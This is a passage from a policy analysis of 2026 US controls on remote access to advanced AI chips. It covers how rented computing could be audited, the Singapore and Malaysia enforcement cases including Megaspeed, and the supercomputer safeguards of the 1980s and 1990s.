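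The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026, but it was close. Five days earlier, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text adds requirements for companies to track their chips and that the House expected to vote within days. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which would give the November rule firmer legal support.

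### Who has been using the chips?

Before the November rule, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that the United States might later need audits of rented computing. The rule limits computing for companies from restricted countries, which gives such audits an immediate purpose.

Billing records are a natural place to start because operators already keep them. They show which account had which chips, for how long and at what price. An auditor can compare them with the computing the site was able to provide. Suppose an operator has 8,000 H100s, which could supply 5.76 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Customers paid for 3.5 million, the operator used 1 million itself, and repairs account for 300,000. That leaves 960,000 chip-hours with no recorded user, equivalent to 1,333 chips running all month. This is above the legal threshold of 758 H100s, so the auditor would need to find out whether that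 capacity was idle.

Electricity data can help show whether the chips were busy or idle. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one perhaps 100, so 1,333 busy chips would use about 0.8 megawatts more than idle ones. The whole site might draw 10 megawatts, so the 8% difference should be visible on the meters. If the chips had been busy, the billing records were incomplete, but the meter readings would not identify the missing customer.

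Power meters are less useful for tracking one customer among many. Training BLOOM, an open language model, in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 1.5% of the capacity of a 10-megawatt site. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such measurements raise false alarms.

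Software can do better by combining data on power, network traffic and chip activity. In one study that Ansari describes, a program correctly identified AI training 95% of the time across ten types of model. The data came from a cooperative computing centre, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who want to hide their activity. Detecting training would also settle only part of the legal question, because an auditor would still not know whether a Chinese company was training a language model or a shopping recommender, which the November rule exempts.

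#### Peak use and total use

Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators report the total number of operations each customer performed. The operator multiplies the chip's top speed by the share of that speed the customer achieved, the running time in seconds and the number of chips. For example, 700 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That figure is useful for spotting large training runs, but BIS's threshold appears to depend on capacity at one time. A usage report should therefore also include each customer's peak number of chips.

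#### What the logs leave out

Auditors can check a customer's claims against access logs, which record when each account connected, from which internet address and to which machines. If a company says its engineers all work in Jakarta but its account connects every day from Shenzhen, the auditor has good reason to ask questions. But logs don't show who is using the account, and the address may belong to an intermediary. Network records can show how much data went where, but encryption usually hides its contents.

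Resale is a bigger problem because the operator's logs may show only one account and one payer for a reseller such as Straitline. The auditor then needs the reseller's records to learn who used the chips. A partnership can require every reseller to accept the same audit, but a Malaysian auditor may have no power to enforce that requirement in Singapore.

Incomplete logs cause similar trouble. The comparison with chip-hours can reveal that records are missing, but cannot recreate them.

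The auditor could therefore report only that the recorded customers account for 98% of the chip-hours, that none of the customers it investigated appears to have a Chinese parent company, and that resellers bought a fifth of the computing. These findings would not rule out use of the site by a company from a restricted country.

### Who should do the checking?

Four kinds of auditor are available, and each has a serious weakness.

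| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Needs consent, but can make access a licence condition | Knows the rules, but has few staff abroad | No stake in the operator, but represents one of the two governments |
| Host government | Can order entry and demand records under its own law | Knows local companies, but may lack chip specialists | Weak if it owns the operator or wants the investment |
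| Private firm | Depends on the contract | Can hire specialists in many countries | Weak if the operator chooses and pays it |
| Chip seller | Can make access a condition of sale and run software on the chips | Knows the hardware best | Makes money from the operator |

The chip seller increasingly acts as an auditor. Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery and says it will continue to do so. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the report. Nvidia can get such lists more easily than most governments could, because a neocloud that refuses may get no chips.

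The lists may also increase Nvidia's legal exposure, because it can less easily claim ignorance of a prohibited use when it has the customer's name on file. That gives Nvidia a reason to read the lists carefully. But it would lose sales by reporting a large buyer, and it can relax its own rules. The Super Micro case suggests that relying on sellers is risky, since the three men charged include an executive and another senior employee.

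Avellar and Grunewald prefer methods that rely heavily on private companies, because BIS is short of staff and modern technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but they expect this would not fully close the gap. No system for accrediting independent auditors exists yet, and they suggest that BIS create one. Accreditation would help ensure that auditors are skilled, but an auditor that depends on an operator for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. BIS or the host government could assign the auditor and have the operator pay a fixed fee, then repeat a few audits to see whether the results agree.

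The auditors can also work together. BIS could choose the serial numbers on the morning of a visit, host officials could ensure access to every room, and a private specialist could test the chips. The operator would find it harder to influence all three than any one of them.

### Security, secrecy and sovereignty

Operators worry that verification could make a data centre less secure. Software that reports on thousands of chips gives attackers another target, and a central database of inspection photographs, which Avellar and Grunewald propose, would show thieves where to find expensive equipment. The size of the risk depends on what the auditor collects. A timed signal needs only a random number and a signed reply, and need not give anyone control of the chip or access to a customer's data. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outside specialists can examine its code. The operator could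 keep the photographs under seal, while BIS keeps only a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

Usage logs raise the same secrecy concerns as customer files. In routine reports, operators can replace customers' names with codes and identify only the large accounts. Coded reports are enough for adding up chip-hours, but an auditor who suspects a false identity needs the customer's name and possibly the contract and bank records. The agreement can limit who sees those files and forbid their use for any other purpose, such as helping an American competitor, though a foreign operator still has to trust the United States to respect those limits.

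Host governments may object to American inspectors on their territory, or to an order for their companies to send chips to an American embassy. Host officials could instead lead the visits and receive the chips at a customs office, with an American observer present. This would be slower, and the result would depend more on the host government's good faith. Timed signals do not require inspectors to enter the country, though a government might still dislike having an American company monitor equipment there.

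Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, also complained of unequal treatment. He told Martin that the new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed checks now faced more. He added that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. A host government could reasonably ask American-run data centres in its country to accept the same inspections as local ones, which would also give inspectors access to most of the chips in the Qatar deal.

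## How do two governments enforce the rules together?

Joint enforcement combines the powers of two governments, which usually share information and sometimes visit a site together, then run separate investigations under their own laws. For example, an auditor who finds 40 servers missing from a data centre in Johor can report the loss but cannot go looking for them. Malaysian police can search a local warehouse, and American investigators can make Nvidia or Dell hand over sales records.

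The public record is most complete for Singapore and Malaysia. Both governments say they want to help but complain of missing information. Singapore's prime minister says the United States did not provide all the information Singapore asked for. Malaysia's trade minister says his officials cannot enforce the American rules because they don't know who imports the chips.

### Officers and end-use checks

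BIS posts export control officers in American embassies and consulates. They work with local officials and carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an item is where it should be and is being used as declared. If a Thai company applied to buy 2,000 H100s, an officer could visit before BIS decided on the licence to see whether the company had a building with enough power. An officer could also visit after the shipment to check whether the servers had arrived.

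In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about a dozen export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and Helsinki. Most cover a region, and CNAS researchers have noted that a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS had nobody based in Latin America, so embassy staff or agents sent from the United States would have to carry out a check in Brazil.

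BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, across every kind of goods it controls. If a dozen officers had done them all, each would have made about 125. At that pace, one officer could visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once a year and have time for only eight other checks in the region. Quarterly visits would take nearly four officers.

Not every project will hold advanced chips, and BIS, which has sought a much larger budget since 2024, may now have more officers. Even so, BIS would need local officials or private auditors for most routine visits.

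A host government can let US officers check a company, send its own officials with them, or refuse. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can begin moving the company to the Entity List after another 60. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List. The policy pressures the host government by restricting its companies, including any that were willing to be checked.

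### What the two sides can share

Trade records are the easiest to compare. Suppose an American exporter declares 500 servers sent to a company in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian records can show whether the servers arrived, and whether the same company later declared 500 boxes of "computer components" bound for Hong Kong. Investigators need both countries' records to follow the whole journey. American export filings also don't cover servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia.

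Police forces can share a tip by phone, but evidence for a trial takes longer because a court may accept it only if it came through a formal request. The United States has general treaties on legal assistance in criminal cases with Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but not with Singapore or Indonesia. Singapore can still help under its own law, case by case. A country can often refuse a formal request if the conduct would not be a crime there.

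American law also limits what information the US government can share. The Commerce Department can generally share confidential licence information only if the secretary decides that this is in the national interest. Grand jury evidence is also secret, although a judge can allow prosecutors to share it for use in a foreign criminal investigation. Officials may therefore find it harder to discuss a case with a partner country once the Justice Department takes it over.

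#### Penalties

Each country prosecutes its own offences. Someone who wilfully breaks US export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, if the United States can take them into custody. Officials from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November that they had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

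In Singapore, fraud by false representation also carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore's courts can try the defendants, and its police can seize local property bought with the proceeds. Malaysia can impose prison terms and heavy fines under its Strategic Trade Act.

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a trial, a faster penalty that a partner government cannot match. Listing the company does not recover chips it already has.

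### What if the conduct is legal in the partner country?

A trader in Singapore who breaks a US export rule may not have broken a Singaporean one. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares American legal powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and shows how common this gap is even among close allies.

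| American power | What it allows | What the allies have |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Requiring a licence to export named goods | Similar lists, and most can add goods on their own |
| Foreign direct product rule | Controlling foreign-made goods built with American technology | No meaningful equivalent |
| Entity List | Requiring a licence to supply named companies, for broad security reasons | Narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions |
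| End-use controls | Restricting goods because of their purpose, including making advanced chips | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |

Allies can do a lot with ordinary control lists. The Netherlands used one in June 2023 to restrict chip-making machines, relying on a public-security provision in EU law. Japan restricted 23 types of chip-making equipment the same year under a law it first passed in 1949. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers only partly explains why allies' controls are looser than American ones, and that enforcement staff and political will also matter.

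A control list mainly lets a country stop goods at its own border. The Netherlands, for example, can block the export of a machine to China. If a buyer in another country later resells that machine to a Chinese company, Dutch law has no equivalent of the American rule that covers such resales.

CSIS also found that no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name. Taiwan has since done so, adding Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in June 2025 to its own list of companies that exporters need permission to supply.

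The survey does not cover Southeast Asia or Brazil. Singapore and Malaysia both have laws on strategic goods, based largely on internationally agreed lists, with extra provisions for goods that might end up in weapons of mass destruction. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries".

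Whether there is a local case can therefore depend on what the suspect told the supplier. Suppose a trader tells Dell that 100 servers are for an office in Singapore and then ships them to Shenzhen. The trader has broken US export rules and may also have committed fraud in Singapore. If the trader instead buys the servers from a local reseller who asks no questions, and fills in the customs forms honestly, the shipment still breaks US rules, but a Singaporean prosecutor may have nothing to charge.

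The gap is even wider for rented computing. A Malaysian operator that openly rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing needs an American licence under the November 2026 rule. Malaysia's trade controls would not cover the rental, because the operator has deceived nobody and moved nothing across a border.

### Singapore's server-fraud cases

Singapore's prosecutions show how much a government can do with fraud law. In February 2025, the police and customs began investigating several companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases, and prosecutors charged three men that month. The Ministry of Home Affairs says no other country had asked Singapore to investigate.

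The case has grown since. On 1 July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies, and by then the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Dell and Super Micro servers that may have contained Nvidia chips had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. On 6 July prosecutors brought nine more charges against one of the defendants, six for fraud and three for money laundering. He allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

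Prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The new defendant, a company director, faces 41 charges over 917 servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he is accused of consenting to fraud in the purchase of servers, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that he is accused of consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped to run. If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips, almost ten times the number of H100s that triggers the American remote-access rule.

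These are still allegations, and the authorities have publicly traced the servers only as far as Malaysia. Prosecutors may not need to trace them further, because a false statement to Dell about who would use a server could be fraud wherever the server ended up. That makes the case easier to prove, but convictions alone would not show that any chips reached China.

Suppliers' records are important in a case like this, and many are in the United States. Singapore asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and had received only limited help by November 2026, according to Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. Relying on Super Micro as a witness is also difficult, because prosecutors in a separate American case allege that people inside the company took part in smuggling. If its staff knew where a shipment was going,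 a defendant in Singapore could argue that nobody had deceived the company.

### Megaspeed

Both governments have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company facing one of the largest diversion allegations. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

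The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore's investigation into Megaspeed was part of the wider one that its police and customs began in February 2025.

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that they checked goods, documents and compliance with end-use rules. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US departments call Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the American criminal investigation.

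The visit did not establish where the chips had gone, and seventeen months later the two governments were still trying to find out who had used them. Part of the reason may be that the company has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore could get American agents into an office in Singapore, but not into a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

On 12 November 2026 Singapore announced that it had found insufficient evidence that Huang had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, citing the limited information it had received. The police gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

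The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November. Liang reports that one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply the seven companies. The listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

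Much of what is publicly known about Megaspeed therefore concerns the investigations rather than the chips. Officials have confirmed the joint visit, the end of Nvidia's sales and Huang's warning, but they have not publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Nvidia has said it "substantially" accounted for the missing chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect Huang of having worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

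Senior Democrats on two US House committees questioned the delay, asking the commerce secretary whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). They set a 1 December deadline for an answer. In their joint statement, the departments describe a normal transfer from one agency to another.

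Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said at a press conference that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming", according to the reporter Wong (2026) in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Grand-jury secrecy could explain some of the gaps, but neither government has given a reason.

### Malaysia

#### The permit requirement

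Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods at the time, so the government relied on a part of the act that covers unlisted goods. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the goods.

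Malaysia no longer has to prove a breach of American law to act against a smuggler who declares AI servers as ordinary computer parts. But the requirement applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not make buyers register chips that stay in the country, and it does not cover renting chips out.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that officials could not enforce the new American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With that list, Malaysia could record who has the chips and check later whether the chips are still there.

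The United States may not have had a complete list to give. Before the November rule, most buyers in Malaysia needed no American licence, and chips that came directly from Taiwan left no American export record. Nvidia and the server builders probably knew more than BIS. The new rule should produce much better records, because exporters must now apply for a licence or, when they supply American companies, report their shipments. The commerce secretary could then decide that sharing those records with Malaysia is in the national interest.

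Malaysia could also collect the information itself by requiring import permits. It would then not have to wait for Washington, and it would learn about American-owned data centres as well as local ones.

#### The trade agreement

In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that went further than the permit requirement. It agreed to align itself with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them, for example by supplying goods that American companies could not. It also agreed to help restrict dealings with companies on American blacklists.

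In principle, these terms would close much of the legal gap that CSIS describes. Malaysia would still need its own laws or regulations to apply them, because the agreement does not by itself give Malaysian customs officers the power to seize a server. The agreement's future is also uncertain, because in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia much of its reason to sign.

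By December the two governments were still negotiating over chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused to extend the condition to other investors and said Chinese companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

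That dispute is about factories, so it does not directly affect who may use Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor. But it suggests that Malaysia's government would resist keeping Chinese companies out of the country, even though it may be willing to help keep American chips away from them.

#### The data-centre law

Malaysia said on 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule, that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes this to Reuters. The government had not decided what the law would contain.

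Such a law could cover what the permit requirement leaves out by making operators register their chips, name their large customers and open their records to Malaysian inspectors. If it also banned rentals that break American rules, Malaysia would be enforcing another country's policy against customers it may want to keep. A law limited to registration and disclosure would be easier to defend in parliament and would still give BIS much of the evidence it lacks.

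Malaysia has relied on instructions to the industry. It told the operators of its 117 approved projects not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease them capacity or do business with them. The News International describes this both as a request and as an order, so it's unclear what would happen to an operator that ignored it. If operators comply, the companies will find it harder to find somewhere to house servers they already own, which the Entity List cannot easily achieve by itself.

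### What each side contributed

The two governments brought different things to these cases.

| Case | How it began | What the partner did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's server-fraud cases | Singapore's own investigation, February 2025 | Charged five people and six companies, and seized S$56 million in assets | Gave limited help with information on Super Micro |
| Megaspeed | American monitoring in 2024, then a separate Singaporean investigation | Joined the site visit, questioned people and barred Huang | Obtained Nvidia's records and blacklisted seven companies |
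| Malaysian airport seizures, 2026 | Action by Malaysian customs | Stopped and seized two shipments | No publicly known role |

Only one of the three began with American information. BIS can detect unusual sales because it can question Nvidia and the server builders, and it can cut off a buyer anywhere in the world. Singapore and Malaysia can stop a shipment, question a local director or freeze a bank account, but Singapore could not make Nvidia produce its records. The United States could not have seized the assets in Singapore without local help.

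In the cases that have led to arrests or seizures in Asia, the partner country had a law of its own to apply. The two governments cooperated most closely in the Megaspeed case, yet neither has announced charges against the company.

### How the five countries responded

Singapore and Malaysia both responded to the November rule by promising to cooperate while asking for something in return. Singapore's ministries said they would study the rule and look for ways to give local businesses "trusted access" to the chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). A government spokesperson also said that Singapore did not condone companies using the country to get around other nations' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

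On 17 November Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. The two governments had also agreed to keep talking about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

A week later Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with the United States on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He gave no details. The mechanism could be a standing promise to admit BIS officers within a few days, with Singaporean police present. This would let Singapore help without adopting American export law, though BIS would still have to find the staff.

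Malaysia responded more hurriedly. On 18 November, Johari said that data centres should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He was also asking Washington to explain it, particularly the licensing requirements and, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), services to third parties. The government planned to notify all 117 projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day, a deputy minister said that customs and other agencies would help to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

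Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have announced comparable steps. Thailand has an immediate case to consider, because one of the blacklisted Megaspeed companies is registered there. Indonesia has no general legal-assistance treaty with the United States, so turning a tip into evidence for an American court would take longer. Brazil has such a treaty but is far from where any BIS officer is usually posted.

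### Can a country get off the list?

BIS does not appear to have set a test for removing a country, such as a score or number of seizures that would show the risk of diversion had fallen. The five governments can argue their case in comments on the rule.

Singapore's best argument is that sales figures overstate its role. Tham reports that Nvidia attributed 22% of its 2025 revenue to Singapore, but customers there used only about 1% of its chips. Most of the other chips billed to Singapore never entered the country. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect a server that goes directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Singapore company paid for it.

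Some risk remains, though, because a company that orders chips in Singapore for delivery elsewhere is harder to check than one that installs them in Singapore, and the fraud cases involve intermediaries of the first kind. Singapore could address this by requiring those companies to disclose the final user of each large order, whether or not the chips pass through its port.

The United States has shown that it will loosen its rules for a partner, as it did for the UAE in July 2026. But the UAE had also offered investment and military help, so good enforcement alone might not have been enough to win looser rules.

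Singapore may find it easier to get approval for named companies, as the UAE did, than to be removed from the list. BIS could approve a few well-run data centres and keep checking everyone else, which would fit Singapore's request for trusted access. Malaysia has many more projects and less complete records, so it would probably need a register of its chips before any such approvals.

American policy is also hard to predict. On 20 November President Trump told reporters that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, because China would take them all. He also said he had not briefed his officials. Three days later the Commerce Department announced its chip deal with Qatar.

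## What did earlier controls on supercomputers ask of foreign sites?

In the 1980s and 1990s the United States sold supercomputers abroad with conditions on who could use them. American officials feared that a buyer would keep the machine in place but let weapons designers run programs on it, so they required guards, approved users, daily logs and inspections. Remote access to an AI data centre raises much the same problem.

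These sales fell under a wider system of Cold War export controls, in which the United States already offered other countries easier access to its technology if they tightened their own controls.

### CoCom and the countries outside it

The United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of goods that needed a licence for export to the Soviet bloc. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes CoCom as an exclusive, informal organisation that worked largely out of public view. Any member could veto another's sale. Johnston (1998) notes in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lacks this veto.

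CoCom could not control what happened in non-member countries, so a company in Vienna could lawfully buy an American computer and sell it on to Moscow. CoCom's members called for measures against such re-exports at a meeting in 1982, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The United States also made its own arrangements with Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and others.

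Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act gave these countries a reason to cooperate. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a country that promised to adopt CoCom's "five essential elements" of an effective export-control system received the same licensing treatment as a CoCom member. It therefore had a defined set of controls to work towards, which Singapore and Malaysia lack today.

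Congress also offered a bigger reward. The president was supposed to certify countries with strong enough controls, and American companies could then have sold them almost anything without a licence. The National Academies found that the executive branch had not certified any country by 1991.

#### Import certificates

The system routinely used two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. Suppose an Austrian engineering firm wanted an American computer in 1988. It first promised its own government that it would bring the computer into Austria and not re-export it without permission. The government recorded the promise and issued an import certificate, which the firm sent to the American seller. The seller attached the certificate to its licence application and shipped the computer once it had the licence.

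When the computer arrived, the firm took the customs papers back to the Austrian government, which issued a second document confirming delivery. The seller passed this document to the American licensing office. If the confirmation never came, American officials knew which shipment to ask about, and the Austrian government could visit the firm responsible for it.

India used a similar certificate for American technology. In a later version from DGFT, India's foreign trade directorate, the importer promises not to divert the goods on the way, export them without written permission, or pass them to anyone else in India without written approval. *The Foreign Trade (Regulation) Rules, 1993* (Government of India, 1993) legally required importers to keep these promises, so an Indian official could act against a company that broke an American condition, which is difficult in Singapore today. The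 United States later stopped requiring the certificates, as an Indian minister confirmed in *Exemption of Import Certificate* (Lok Sabha, 2006).

Malaysia would also learn from import certificates who is importing AI chips, but the certificates don't record what happens to the chips after delivery.

### The Japanese and Indian sales

By the early 1980s Japan could build supercomputers too, so a buyer that disliked American conditions could buy from Japan instead. In 1984 the two countries agreed on a plan to control sales to everyone except themselves and Canada. According to Johnston, the plan was a set of informal guidelines, and American manufacturers complained that Japan applied them less strictly.

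Johnston writes that the system nevertheless worked until the middle or late 1980s, mainly because supercomputers were hard to acquire or run in secret. They were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years.

In November 1984, India concluded a memorandum of understanding with the United States on technology transfer. *Written Answers to Questions* (1985), from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament, records that the memorandum would cover everything on the American lists of controlled commercial and military goods. India then asked for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours instead of more than 150, but it could also help to design nuclear weapons, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

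The United States and India argued about safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India had objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. India was also considering a Japanese machine. The United States and Japan had agreed the month before on ground rules for competing over the sale, and Washington was already complaining that the Japanese were not following them.

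The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987. India had wanted a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14, for $20 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, an Indian minister told parliament that the processors were identical and the cheaper model simply had less capacity (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1987). The United States had therefore limited how much computing power India received without withholding the technology.

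The United States seems to have kept more control over the site than the reports from 1986 suggested. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer, at a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, was under direct American security until 1994. There is also some evidence that the restrictions on its users worked. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to do "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials later cited the story as evidence that their safeguards worked. Cray had a commercial interest in saying so, but the newspaper had printed the story as a complaint about American highhandedness, which makes it more believable. The story shows that the safeguards stopped people who were open about their purpose, but it would have been harder to stop a missile designer who used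 a weather scientist's password.

#### The second Cray

India ordered another Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the sale failed. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that the company built the $10 million machine while American officials argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992. By then the computer was so dated that Cray could not find another buyer and used it to test spare parts.

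Meanwhile, India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though far less powerful than Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. India could use its own machines for nuclear work without another country's permission.

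Americans disagreed about what to conclude from India building its own computer, the Param. A US Chamber of Commerce official called the episode "a horror story" that had hurt both trade and security. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, said it "vindicates our policy", because India had been forced to build a computer it could not buy. According to Johnston, others who shared his view argued that the delay had held back India's secret weapons work. Both sides may be right. A delay of a few years can be valuable, but once the Param existed, the United States had neither a sale nor any safeguards at the Bangalore site.

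### What a safeguard plan required

The conditions for such supercomputer sales later appeared in Supplement No. 3 to *Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations. The 2001 text contains 36 safeguards, from which BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, chose the ones it wanted for each licence. The buyer signed a plan to follow them. The buyer's government certified the plan and agreed to tell the United States about warning signs, such as a change of ownership.

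The computer had to stay in one secure building, with guards and round-the-clock supervision. The seller kept its own staff at the site or readily available, did all the maintenance, and stored the spare parts where only its staff could reach them. Long after delivery, the United States could still respond to a violation by stopping the supply of parts.

A committee of experts from the host country and the seller approved every account. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not have passwords, and nobody else could use the computer on their behalf. That last condition covers the kind of indirect use that a reseller such as Straitline makes possible. But the condition depended on a person's nationality, while the November 2026 rule depends on where a company has its headquarters.

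The controls limited what even approved users could run. They could test a new program, such as a storm model, in a "development" mode, where security staff could inspect it. Before the program could use the computer's full power, the staff and the seller's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved purpose. After that, users could not change it without approval. The computer recorded how each certified program behaved, and the staff could stop a run and examine its results.

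The licence could also limit the site's monthly processor time, which seems a better measure of total work than BIS's current TPP limit.

Remote use was generally forbidden. If BIS allowed it, each terminal needed a dedicated line and the same physical security as the main site, and security staff had to check the user's identity before every session.

Several parties checked that the site followed these rules. Security staff read the usage logs every day, kept them for at least a year and helped write monthly reports. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, audited the site every quarter. American officials or the seller could inspect the site at short notice at least once a year and examine users' programs and data as well as the logs.

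Banks, insurers, shops and reservation systems usually faced fewer conditions, much as recommender systems are exempt from the November 2026 rule. The earlier concession applied only to computers "solely dedicated" to such work, and BIS could attach the same condition to the exemption for recommender systems.

#### Remote users in later plans

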